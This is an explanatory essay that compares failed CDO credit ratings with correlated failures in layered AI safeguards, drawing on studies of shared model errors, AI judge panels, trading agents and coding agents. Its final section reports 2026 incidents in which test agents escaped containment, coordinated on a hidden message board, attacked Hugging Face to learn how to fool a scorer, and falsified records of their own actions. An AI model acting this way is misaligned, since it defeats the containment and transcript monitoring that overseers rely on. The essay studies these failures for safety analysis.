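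#### Why rising prices hid the correlation

House prices had been rising in those years. A borrower who loses a job while prices are rising can usually sell the house and repay the loan, so the few defaults that occur have mostly unrelated causes. When prices fall across the country, many borrowers at once owe more than their houses are worth.

Suppose prices rise in nine years out of ten, and in those years each of the two loans has a 1 in 18 chance of defaulting, independently of the other. In the tenth year prices fall, and each loan has a 1 in 2 chance of defaulting, again independently. Over all years, each loan defaults 10 per cent of the time and both default 2.8 per cent of the time, so the correlation between their defaults is about 0.2. An analyst with data only from the rising years would find no correlation and estimate that the senior tranche fails 1 time in 324, or 0.3 per cent.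 The true rate is nine times as high, and in a year of falling prices it is 25 per cent.

The real data were worse in one respect, because much of the lending was new. Subprime mortgages, made to borrowers with weak credit, grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so few of them had been through a slump. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a March 2007 call in which Fitch's staff said their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year. They said that if prices instead fell by 1 or 2 per cent a year for an extended period, the model would break down completely, and the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches.

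### How sensitive the grades were

To find out how much such errors matter, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years and repaid half its value if it did. Defaults had a correlation of 0.2 within a pool and were uncorrelated between pools. In each pool, the junior tranche bore losses up to 6 per cent, a middle or "mezzanine" tranche bore the next 6 per cent, and the senior tranche bore the rest. The researchers then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it the same way.

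| Tranche | Original rating | Rating if correlation is 0.6 | Rating if 10% of bonds default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, ordinary CDO | AAA | BBB range | A range |
| Mezzanine, ordinary CDO | BBB range | B range | CCC |
| Senior, CDO-squared | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Mezzanine, CDO-squared | AAA | C | Below the scale |

The two senior tranches and the CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche all started with the same grade but differed in fragility. The ordinary senior tranche lost several grades but almost no value, since doubling the default rate reduced its expected payment by only 0.01 per cent. The CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche lost a quarter of its expected payment when the correlation rose to 0.6, and half when the default rate doubled. Each round of pooling had magnified small errors in the assumptions about the bonds.

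The simulation probably understates the danger for mortgages. Coval and colleagues treated the 40 pools as independent, but pools of American mortgages all depended on the same housing market. Correlation between pools would weaken the senior tranche of the CDO-squared, which looks robust in the table. Such products became common as the share of CDOs backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6 per cent in 1998 to 55 per cent in 2006.

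Coval and colleagues also point out that a default probability does not show under what conditions a default will happen. A bond that fails only after a hurricane and a senior tranche that fails only in a deep recession may have the same rating. The tranche is worse to own because it loses money when the investor's other assets are also falling. If many banks own similar tranches, they all lose money at the same time.

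### What happened to the ratings

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, followed Moody's ratings of 179,760 tranches up to September 2008. Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, many more than once, for a total of 44,989 downgrades. Of the downgrades in the first nine months of 2008, 31 per cent were of tranches rated AAA.

The downgrades were also unusually large. Agencies divide their scales into steps called notches, such as the step from AAA to AA+. The average tranche downgrade was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008, compared with 2.5 in the two years before. Agencies had been badly wrong about the tranches, whereas their ratings of companies had been roughly right and needed only small corrections in a bad year. In 2002, Moody's downgraded 30 per cent of corporate bonds, but by an average of only 1.8 notches.

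The share of all tranches affected is less certain. Benmelech and Dlugosz put it at 6.7 per cent for 2008, based on 442,908 rated tranches at the start of the year. Elsewhere they count 111,988 rated tranches, which would raise the share to about 26 per cent. The smaller count is more plausible because their whole database contains only 179,760 tranches.

The damage was concentrated in housing. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007 and made from other structured securities. On average, about 70 per cent of the assets were backed by home loans, and another 19 per cent were tranches of other CDOs, many of which were themselves exposed to housing. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006. A typical CDO looked diversified because it contained about 150 securities, but most of them depended on house prices in the same country over the same period.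 CDOs of this kind accounted for $218 billion of the $520 billion in losses that financial institutions had recorded by early 2009.

### Whether anyone could have justified the top grade

Better models might have prevented some of these errors. But Pollanen (2026) argues in *When AAA Satisfies Nothing* that even an honest agency with the best possible model would have lacked the information to support so many AAA ratings.

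His argument treats rating as a test that separates securities that will succeed from those that will fail. The base rate, *b*, is the share of candidates that will succeed. Discrimination is the share of good candidates that get the top grade, divided by the share of bad candidates that get it. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a AAA security is good equal the odds for an average candidate multiplied by the discrimination. For AAA securities to succeed with reliability *R*, the agency therefore needs:

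discrimination ≥ *R*/(1 − *R*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*

Suppose that half the candidate securities are good and that AAA means 99.99 per cent reliability. The agency must then be about 10,000 times more likely to approve a good security than a bad one. If it approved all of 10,000 good securities, it could approve only one of 10,000 bad ones.

An agency's information limits how well it can tell good securities from bad ones. If the most reassuring facts it can observe are 100 times as common among good securities as among bad ones, no formula based on those facts can produce a rating with a higher ratio. If half of all securities are good, then at most about 99 per cent of AAA securities can be good, so at least about one in 100 would fail instead of one in 10,000. Rearranging the same loans into tranches adds no information, although an issuer can make the agency's task easier by giving the senior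 tranche a larger cushion against losses.

A AAA rating can be reliable under this bound. If 99 per cent of the companies that seek one are sound, the agency needs discrimination of only about 100 to 1. An agency that is equally careful with companies and CDOs can therefore be justified in giving AAA ratings to the companies but not to the CDOs.

#### The assumptions behind the bound

The mathematics is sound, but applying it to CDOs depends on several choices. Pollanen assumes that no observable fact rules out failure, which is reasonable for mortgages. He takes his ceiling of 100 for discrimination from published credit models instead of estimating it. Those models reach between about 50 and 300 at strict cut-offs if their scores follow bell curves. A target of 99.9 per cent, which is closer to the historical record of AAA companies, would lower the required discrimination to about 1,000.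 That is still ten times the assumed ceiling.

He also counts a downgrade to below investment grade as a failure, even if the security later repays in full. This definition suits an investor who must sell after a downgrade, but the corporate record he uses as a benchmark counts defaults, which are rarer.

The base rate is the weakest assumption, because it comes from hindsight. Pollanen considers 50 per cent generous because Moody's later downgraded more than 80 per cent of its top-rated tranches in the worst-hit groups. But those failures had a single cause, the fall in house prices. If prices had kept rising and 99 per cent of the candidates had survived, the agencies would have needed discrimination of only about 100 to 1. His framework treats the securities as good or bad from the start, but the quality of most of them depended on the economy.

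His conclusion also holds if the argument starts from the slump. Suppose an agency in 2006 put the chance of a national fall in house prices at 10 per cent, and such a fall would make 80 per cent of its AAA tranches fail. Even if none failed without such a fall, the tranches could be at most 92 per cent reliable. To justify 99.99 per cent, the agency would have needed strong evidence that such a fall was almost impossible or that the tranches would survive it, but it had no such evidence.

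Pollanen extends the argument to today's collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs made from company loans. He assumes a base rate of 40 per cent, which would require discrimination of about 15,000 to 1. No AAA CLO tranche has ever lost principal, but he replies that this record comes mostly from good years. In early 2009 the assets behind these tranches were worth less than the tranches, and in June 2020 the AAA tranches of 12.5 per cent of reporting CLOs failed S&P's own model test. However, the tranches lost no principal in either episode, and he gives no direct evidence for the 40 per cent. This part of the argument is a reason for caution about the AAA grade but doesn't show that it is wrong.

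#### Showing the assumption beside the grade

Pollanen would have agencies publish a range of results instead of one grade. In his example, a security has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving at the average historical correlation, 99.5 per cent at the highest, 92 per cent under moderate stress and 65 per cent under severe stress.

Moody's now calculates expected losses under low, medium and high correlation and weights the results 70, 20 and 10 per cent, according to *A Theory of Credit Rating Criteria* by Guo, Kou and colleagues. If those three cases were the rows of the two-loan table, the senior tranche's expected loss would be 2.26 per cent, more than double the figure for independent loans. This is better than using one correlation, but an investor who sees only the final grade still cannot tell how bad the worst case is.

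### Incentives as a rival explanation

Other critics blame the agencies' financial incentives more than their models. The issuer of a security pays the agency that rates it and can switch to another agency. In 2006 Moody's earned 44 per cent of its revenue from structured products. In an email that American regulators later published, an analyst at one agency complained that its model missed half of a deal's risk and that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

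There is good evidence that at least one agency departed from its own model. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that those with larger upward adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. In an earlier version, they reported that AAA tranches were on average 12.1 per cent larger than the model implied. The increase comes out of the cushion. If the model allowed $70 million of a $100 million pool to be AAA, the adjustment would raise this to about $78.5 million and shrink the cushion by more than a quarter, from $30 million to $21.5 million.

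The evidence on rating shopping, in which an issuer picks the most generous agency, is less clear. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested for it with 30,499 tranches from the pools of their 534 CDOs. After they adjusted for the type and age of the security, tranches with only one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. Among AAA tranches, the difference was 13.8 points, though it was smaller and not statistically significant in another version of the analysis. Without adjustment, tranches with more ratings were downgraded more often (13 per cent of those with one rating, 16 per cent with two and 22 per cent with three). The adjusted comparison is more informative, but it depends on adjusting for the right differences. Benmelech and Dlugosz doubt that shopping caused the collapse, because more than 80 per cent of the tranches had at least two ratings.

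A second agency's rating may have done little to catch errors in the first. S&P and Moody's gave the same initial grade to 70 per cent of the tranches that both rated. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches of CDOs defaulted more often if both agencies had rated them than if only one had. The two agencies often disagreed about correlation but approved AAA tranches of the same size, and each adjusted its result upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. On this account, competition for fees was a common cause of the two agencies' errors.

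An issuer can also exploit how a grade is defined, even if no one misjudges a risk. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an agency considers only the probability of any loss and rates a debt A. If the issuer splits the debt in two, the junior part suffers a loss exactly when the original would have, so it keeps its A. The senior part may rise to AA, which would improve the average grade without changing the total risk. An agency that rates by expected loss would probably downgrade the junior part.

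#### Weighing the two explanations

Payment by issuers does not by itself explain the collapse of mortgage-security ratings. Companies also pay for their ratings, and corporate downgrades were much milder. The agencies had far more evidence about companies, so they had less room to choose flattering assumptions. For mortgage securities, they could defend several estimates of default correlation, and they earned more if they chose a low one.

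Ignorance of the limits of Li's formula doesn't fully explain the failure either. Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, popularized the idea that the formula caused the crisis, but he also wrote that people had largely ignored warnings about its limits. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, found that investment bank modellers did not accept its results uncritically and were sometimes highly critical of it.

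Incentives help to explain why the errors favoured issuers and why agencies approved so many AAA tranches. Even a scrupulous agency using Fitch's model, which assumed rising house prices, would have been wrong when prices fell. Changing who pays for ratings would have reduced the damage, but the agencies also needed evidence about a national slump to justify the top grade.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

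Layered AI safeguards resemble the senior tranche of a CDO, because harm occurs only if every layer fails, and the risk depends just as heavily on how correlated the failures are. A developer who uses one highly rated model to monitor another is building something like a CDO-squared, because an error about how much the two models have in common also makes the risk estimate for the combined system wrong.

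AI safety ratings also have a conflict of interest like the one in credit ratings. It is worse in one way, because AI developers usually apply their own capability thresholds, while a bond issuer at least has to find an outside agency.

Pollanen's arithmetic applies to any certificate of safety. If half of all models were unsafe in some respect, and safe models passed a test 100 times as often as unsafe ones, the test could support a claim of 99 per cent reliability, but not 99.99 per cent. The actual share of AI models that are unsafe is unknown, so an evaluator cannot calculate how good the test has to be.

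Access tiers differ from tranches in who bears the losses. Junior investors agree to take the first losses, which protects senior investors, but users on a lower access tier don't absorb harm for those above them. Serious misuse at any tier can also hurt people who have no account.

### Where the comparison breaks

Credit analysts have a long record of defaults. Moody's database of corporate ratings goes back to 1970 and covers more than 380,000 debts, but it was little help with subprime mortgages. AI safeguards have a much shorter record of failures, and each new model makes it less relevant. A joint failure of two safeguards is also easier to overlook than a missed payment. An analyst could apply a Gaussian copula to AI safeguards today, but would have to guess the correlation with even less evidence than the rating agencies had.

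Finance also has market prices, which let outsiders see when investors disagree with a grade. An index of subprime securities originally rated BBB fell from a high of 98.35 to about 5 by August 2008. In January 2026, according to Pollanen, AAA loan obligations paid investors 0.98 percentage points above a benchmark rate, while AAA corporate bonds paid about 0.34 above theirs. The benchmarks differ, and part of the gap reflects how easily investors can sell each product, but the gap suggests that investors do not consider the two AAA grades equally safe. Prices can be badly wrong, as they were before 2007. For AI, outsiders lack even this imperfect signal, because no one trades a security whose value depends on whether two AI safeguards fail together, and a developer's share price reflects that risk along with everything else about the company.

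The largest difference from mortgage defaults is that people trying to misuse an AI model search for a prompt that defeats every layer of safeguards, so the correlation between those layers can jump as soon as someone finds one. A fall in house prices has no target, and homeowners do not look for the conditions that would make the most loans default. Issuers of CDOs did adapt their products to the rating agencies' models, but they did so to get high grades and gained nothing from making the loans default.

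AI researchers have one advantage over the rating agencies, which is that they can test for correlated failures by experiment. They can run the same attack on many models and safeguards thousands of times and record which of them fail on the same attempts. The agencies could not cause a national housing slump to see which loans would default together.

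## Experiments on whether AI models fail together

Researchers have mostly tested for correlated failure by giving many models the same ordinary tasks, such as exam questions, trading decisions or programming problems, and recording which models fail on the same items. Wrong exam answers do little harm, but enough of them can show whether models from different companies make different mistakes.

### Agreement on wrong answers

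*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards that rank models by their answers to multiple-choice questions. One, run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs.

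When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, on average across pairs. Helm questions have three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance figure to 12.7 per cent, but models there agreed 42 per cent of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

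This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. It matters most to someone who runs two models and investigates when their answers differ. On Helm, that check would miss 60 per cent of the questions that both models got wrong. The measure matters less for two filters that can only block a request or let it through, because a request that both miss gets through even if they misread it in different ways.

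Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models agree on their errors. On Hugging Face, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. On Hugging Face, such a pair agreed about 5 points more often than average.

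These factors explained 34 per cent of the variation in agreement on Hugging Face and 61 per cent on Helm, so a buyer who knew all of them could still be surprised by how often two models agreed. For example, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

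#### A simulated job market

To see how shared errors affect people, Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use AI models to screen applicants for the same job. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 firms chose at random, an applicant would have a 0.3 per cent chance of getting no interview. When the firms used 20 different models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If all the firms had used one model, 75 per cent would have got none, because every firm would have picked the same people. Some of the 20 per cent were presumably unsuited to the job, so that figure overstates the harm from shared errors.

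The results were more mixed when each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers. Firms hired the best people, as judged by human ratings, when each used one of the latest models from five companies. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but also more accurate. Firms did worst when they all used the same model, but the applicants who found work then got jobs they liked better, because a few favoured applicants received several offers.

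AI safeguards could exclude people in the same way. If different developers' filters make similar mistakes, they may all refuse the same legitimate security researcher.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the researchers had to adjust for this. In its simplest form, their measure is:

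similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time, so they match on 82 per cent of questions. If they actually match on 91 per cent, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect, and their similarity is 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

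Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models in its band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Errors in the answer key could explain part of it. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions, and every competent model answers those 30 correctly. The faulty key would account for 7.5 per cent of the errors recorded for a weak model with 400, but half of those for a strong model with 60. The strong models would then appear to share mistakes on questions they had all answered correctly. Neither CAPA nor Kim and colleagues' measure can distinguish these correct answers from real shared mistakes.

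Goel and colleagues also studied weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. This held across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, although the pattern was weaker after the researchers adjusted for the gap in accuracy.

### AI models as judges of other models

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for the judged models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Qwen2.5-7B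 did worse on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 41 per cent to the Llama model's 51 per cent.

Shared errors can inflate a grade even if the judge favours no particular style. Suppose a model gets 100 questions out of 1,000 wrong. A judge grades it by comparing its answers with the judge's own, 50 of which are wrong. On 40 of those 50 questions, the model gave the same wrong answer. The judge marks those 40 answers as correct and marks 10 correct answers as wrong, so it records 70 errors instead of 100. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

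#### Panels of judges

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. To find how many independent judges a panel is worth, he used a standard formula from survey statistics, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

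effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time. The panel's majority vote was correct 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

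Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and he deliberately included many questions that people disagreed on. Some of the judges' errors may therefore be reasonable minority opinions. He also tested whether hard questions explained the panel's poor results. Grouping questions by how much people disagreed accounted for only 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's results and those expected from independent judges, or 13.5 per cent with finer groups. But questions that divide people aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges in a larger panel were wrong on 38, 8 and 4 items in three datasets, and cautions that differences in difficulty between items can produce such shared errors without any flaw specific to the models.

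The cause of correlated errors matters to a developer who wants to improve the panel. A different kind of judge might help if the judges share a bias from training, but it might not if the questions are hard for everyone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. The two types made correlated errors, as did the more expensive models from each vendor. The data did not distinguish between several possible causes, including shared training and a tendency to read instructions too literally.

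*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) comes closest to testing checks built from one model. In its main panel, ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Using a different model therefore reduced the correlation, but much of it remained.

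*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why changing the seed may achieve little. Retraining on the same data can correct errors that come from random choices, but it can't supply missing examples.

### Correlation between trading agents

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied models' decisions instead of their answers. The researchers asked seven models to trade an asset in 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between the asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They ran each scenario five times with each model and averaged that model's trades.

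A trader who sees an asset worth $120 on sale for $100 should buy it. Ross and colleagues estimated how strongly each model's trades followed this gap between value and price, and subtracted that part. They call the remainder, which was the model's response to everything else, non-corrective behaviour. They then calculated how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. The researchers measured capability with a knowledge test, MMLU-Pro, and with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Capability and shared provider together explained 58 per cent of the variation between pairs when capability was measured with MMLU-Pro, and 48 per cent when it was measured with Chatbot Arena ratings. Capability was a significant predictor in both cases, but having the same provider was not.

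The 21 pairs are a smaller sample than they seem, because each of the seven models appears in six of them. One unusual model could shift six results at once, so a standard significance test makes the finding look more certain than it is. The evidence about providers is weaker still. The paper's text says seven models took part, but its appendix lists eight, two from each of four companies. If the seven came from that list, only three pairs shared a provider, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Kim and colleagues found such an effect in about 60,000 pairs of models on Hugging Face.

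The remainder is not necessarily a mistake either. A sensible trader may respond to price trends and analysts' views, so capable models could be alike because they interpret these signals correctly. Less capable models might also act more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model.

#### A floor that more models cannot remove

Ross and colleagues use a formula from finance to show why correlation matters when many agents act at once. If *N* models have remainders with variance *v* and average correlation *r*, the variance of their average is:

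variance of the average = (1 − *r*) × *v*/*N* + *r* × *v*

Adding models shrinks the part divided by *N*, because their individual quirks tend to cancel out. The other part, *r* × *v*, comes from what the models have in common, so adding more doesn't change it. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, the *r* × *v* part, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

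| Number of models | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

The researchers checked the formula by repeatedly drawing groups of two to eight models from their data, and the results closely followed the predicted curve. The arithmetic is the same as for Kohli's panels. In these scenarios, no matter how many models were used, they would be worth only about two independent ones.

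The formula describes an average, which suits a market where every trade affects the price, but it does not directly describe a stack of safeguards, where harm occurs only if every layer fails. In both cases, adding models or layers does not remove a shared weakness. However, the figure of 0.010 does not measure how often two safeguards would miss the same request.

#### Markets with shared misinformation

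Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value rose from $100 to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two-thirds. AI agents traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random, and the price moved with the balance of buy and sell orders. The researchers tested three models separately, so all the AI agents in a given market ran on the same model.

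When the agents had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced more of the noise traders. In markets with only AI agents, the average error ranged from about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which traded more cautiously.

The researchers next gave every agent eight comments per round, all falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In markets with only AI agents, the average error rose to between five and seven times the error in a market with only noise traders. The share of the agents' trades that pushed the price towards its true value fell from 100 per cent with neutral comments to 68 per cent for Gemini, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for Sonnet.

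This is a clear example of a common cause, because the same false comments misled all the agents, which had no need to communicate or imitate one another. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, made the largest share of wrong trades, but three models and three runs per condition are too few to show that greater capability caused the damage. A market with several different models might have resisted the comments better or worse. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether models follow instructions planted in their information.

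### Programs that fail on the same tests

Software engineers have long tried to gain reliability through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* is the classic test of this idea. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

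Knight and Leveson then ran a million random tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but some tests made eight programs fail at once. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

#### The experiment repeated with AI agents

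In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

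The most widespread fault was a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions for launching the missile depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so these programs gave the wrong answer. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

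Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful, but most of the gain came from outvoting one bad program. That program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the individual programs' total.

Voting gave much less protection against the shared mistake. The published figures almost exactly match what would happen if 18 of the 48 programs failed the same 419 tests. A group of three would get those tests wrong if it included at least two of the 18, as 31 per cent of all possible groups do. A single program picked at random has a 37.5 per cent chance of being one of the 18, so voting would reduce the risk from this mistake by only about a sixth.

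#### More models and more problems

Ron and colleagues tested only one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They left out very easy and very hard problems and discarded programs that failed basic tests.

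A five-way vote raised the average chance of passing every test on a problem from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24 per cent. Changing the language helped a little, but changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. The best pair of models scored 97 per cent, still below the 98 per cent scored by GPT-OSS, the best single model.

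Counting matching failures can understate how much programs have in common. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. When the researchers read the code, they found that most of the programs relied on the same misconception, which caused them to fail on different tests.

Contrary to the other studies, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, apparently because stronger models avoided simple errors that several weaker models shared. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly, and the strongest models wrote none. Programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

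The studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. A multiple-choice question can have one especially tempting wrong answer, while a program can fail for many reasons. Nogueira and colleagues also didn't test the largest models available. There is good evidence that better models fail more alike on multiple-choice questions, tentative evidence that they do in trading, and evidence of the opposite in programming. A developer should not assume that greater capability makes safeguards' failures either more or less correlated.

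### Implications for access tiers and safety ratings

Most of these experiments compare models from different developers, while a company's access tiers usually share a model or use close relatives. Kim and colleagues' data include one pair of close relatives from Meta, a text-only model and an image-processing model based on it. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time. The results for judges with different seeds and for programs from a single model also suggest that close relatives have much in common. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, probably keeps many of the errors of knowledge and reasoning in the public model it is based on.

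Its refusals need separate consideration because OpenAI deliberately changed them. A model that gives a wrong answer usually lacks some knowledge or skill, but a jailbroken model may have all the knowledge it needs and misjudge only whether to help. None of these studies tested the same jailbreaks on two tiers of one product. Ghanem notes that nobody has directly tested his hypothesis about AI systems with common origins.

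The studies of judges are more relevant to filters and monitoring, since a filter also reads a text and classifies it. If two filters each missed 1 per cent of dangerous requests and their misses had a correlation of 0.39, like the errors of Kohli's judges, both would miss the same request about 40 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. The true correlation could be quite different. Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the questions, and a correlation among such common errors may not apply to rare ones. His questions also came from a fixed set, while attackers look for inputs that defeat every filter.

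The most direct lesson for safety ratings is that a benchmark that relies on an AI judge may be too generous to models that resemble the judge. A unanimous panel of AI judges also provides less evidence than its size suggests. Evaluators can check for these problems by having people grade a sample of the answers. Kim and colleagues also recommend that leaderboards track the correlation between models, which requires no new tests because the leaderboards already have every model's answers. An audit designed to predict shared failures would need additional tests, since ordinary exam questions contain few dangerous requests.

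Goel and colleagues cite research on a safeguard called "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its designers proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two functioned similarly. A developer who counted them as separate layers could therefore overestimate their combined protection.

Extra safeguards may still be useful despite the disappointing results for majority voting. In a vote, several weak judges can overrule the best one, so a panel can do worse than its strongest member. In most layered systems, though, any safeguard can block a request by itself, so a weaker one cannot let through a request that a stronger one blocks.

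## What the incidents of 2026 show about shared causes

In 2026, AI agents from four developers broke into real organisations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking ability. These incidents are the closest thing to field data on correlated failure, but no researcher chose which models were exposed to which faults, and several cases were found only because someone looked for them.

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. One group of cases took place in OpenAI's own systems, another in tests built by a contractor that worked for all four developers, and a third in a British government laboratory.

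### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on the ExploitGym benchmark. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no direct access to the internet. Both restrictions depended on an internal service that supplied the agents with packages of code, and both failed because of weaknesses in that service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the service did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could leave messages there for one another. The service also had a previously unknown flaw that let agents reach the internet, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026).

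Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents did not fail independently, and their behaviour was closer to a bank run than to a shared fault. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, partly out of a general inclination to help their peers.

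Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because some of the benchmark's vulnerabilities could not be exploited in the way the tasks required. The benchmark's developers had not realised this. These agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, which they believed would check how they had reached their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

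Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion independently and began containing it before OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. OpenAI has since said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so there were earlier signs to find. The investigators' remit did not cover why OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the attack. They found that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently only in small trials. Agents may therefore be able to alter the record that a transcript monitor depends on.

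### One contractor and four developers

Irregular is a security company that tests unreleased models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some of its test environments had a live internet connection that the developers did not know about. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that they had no internet access.

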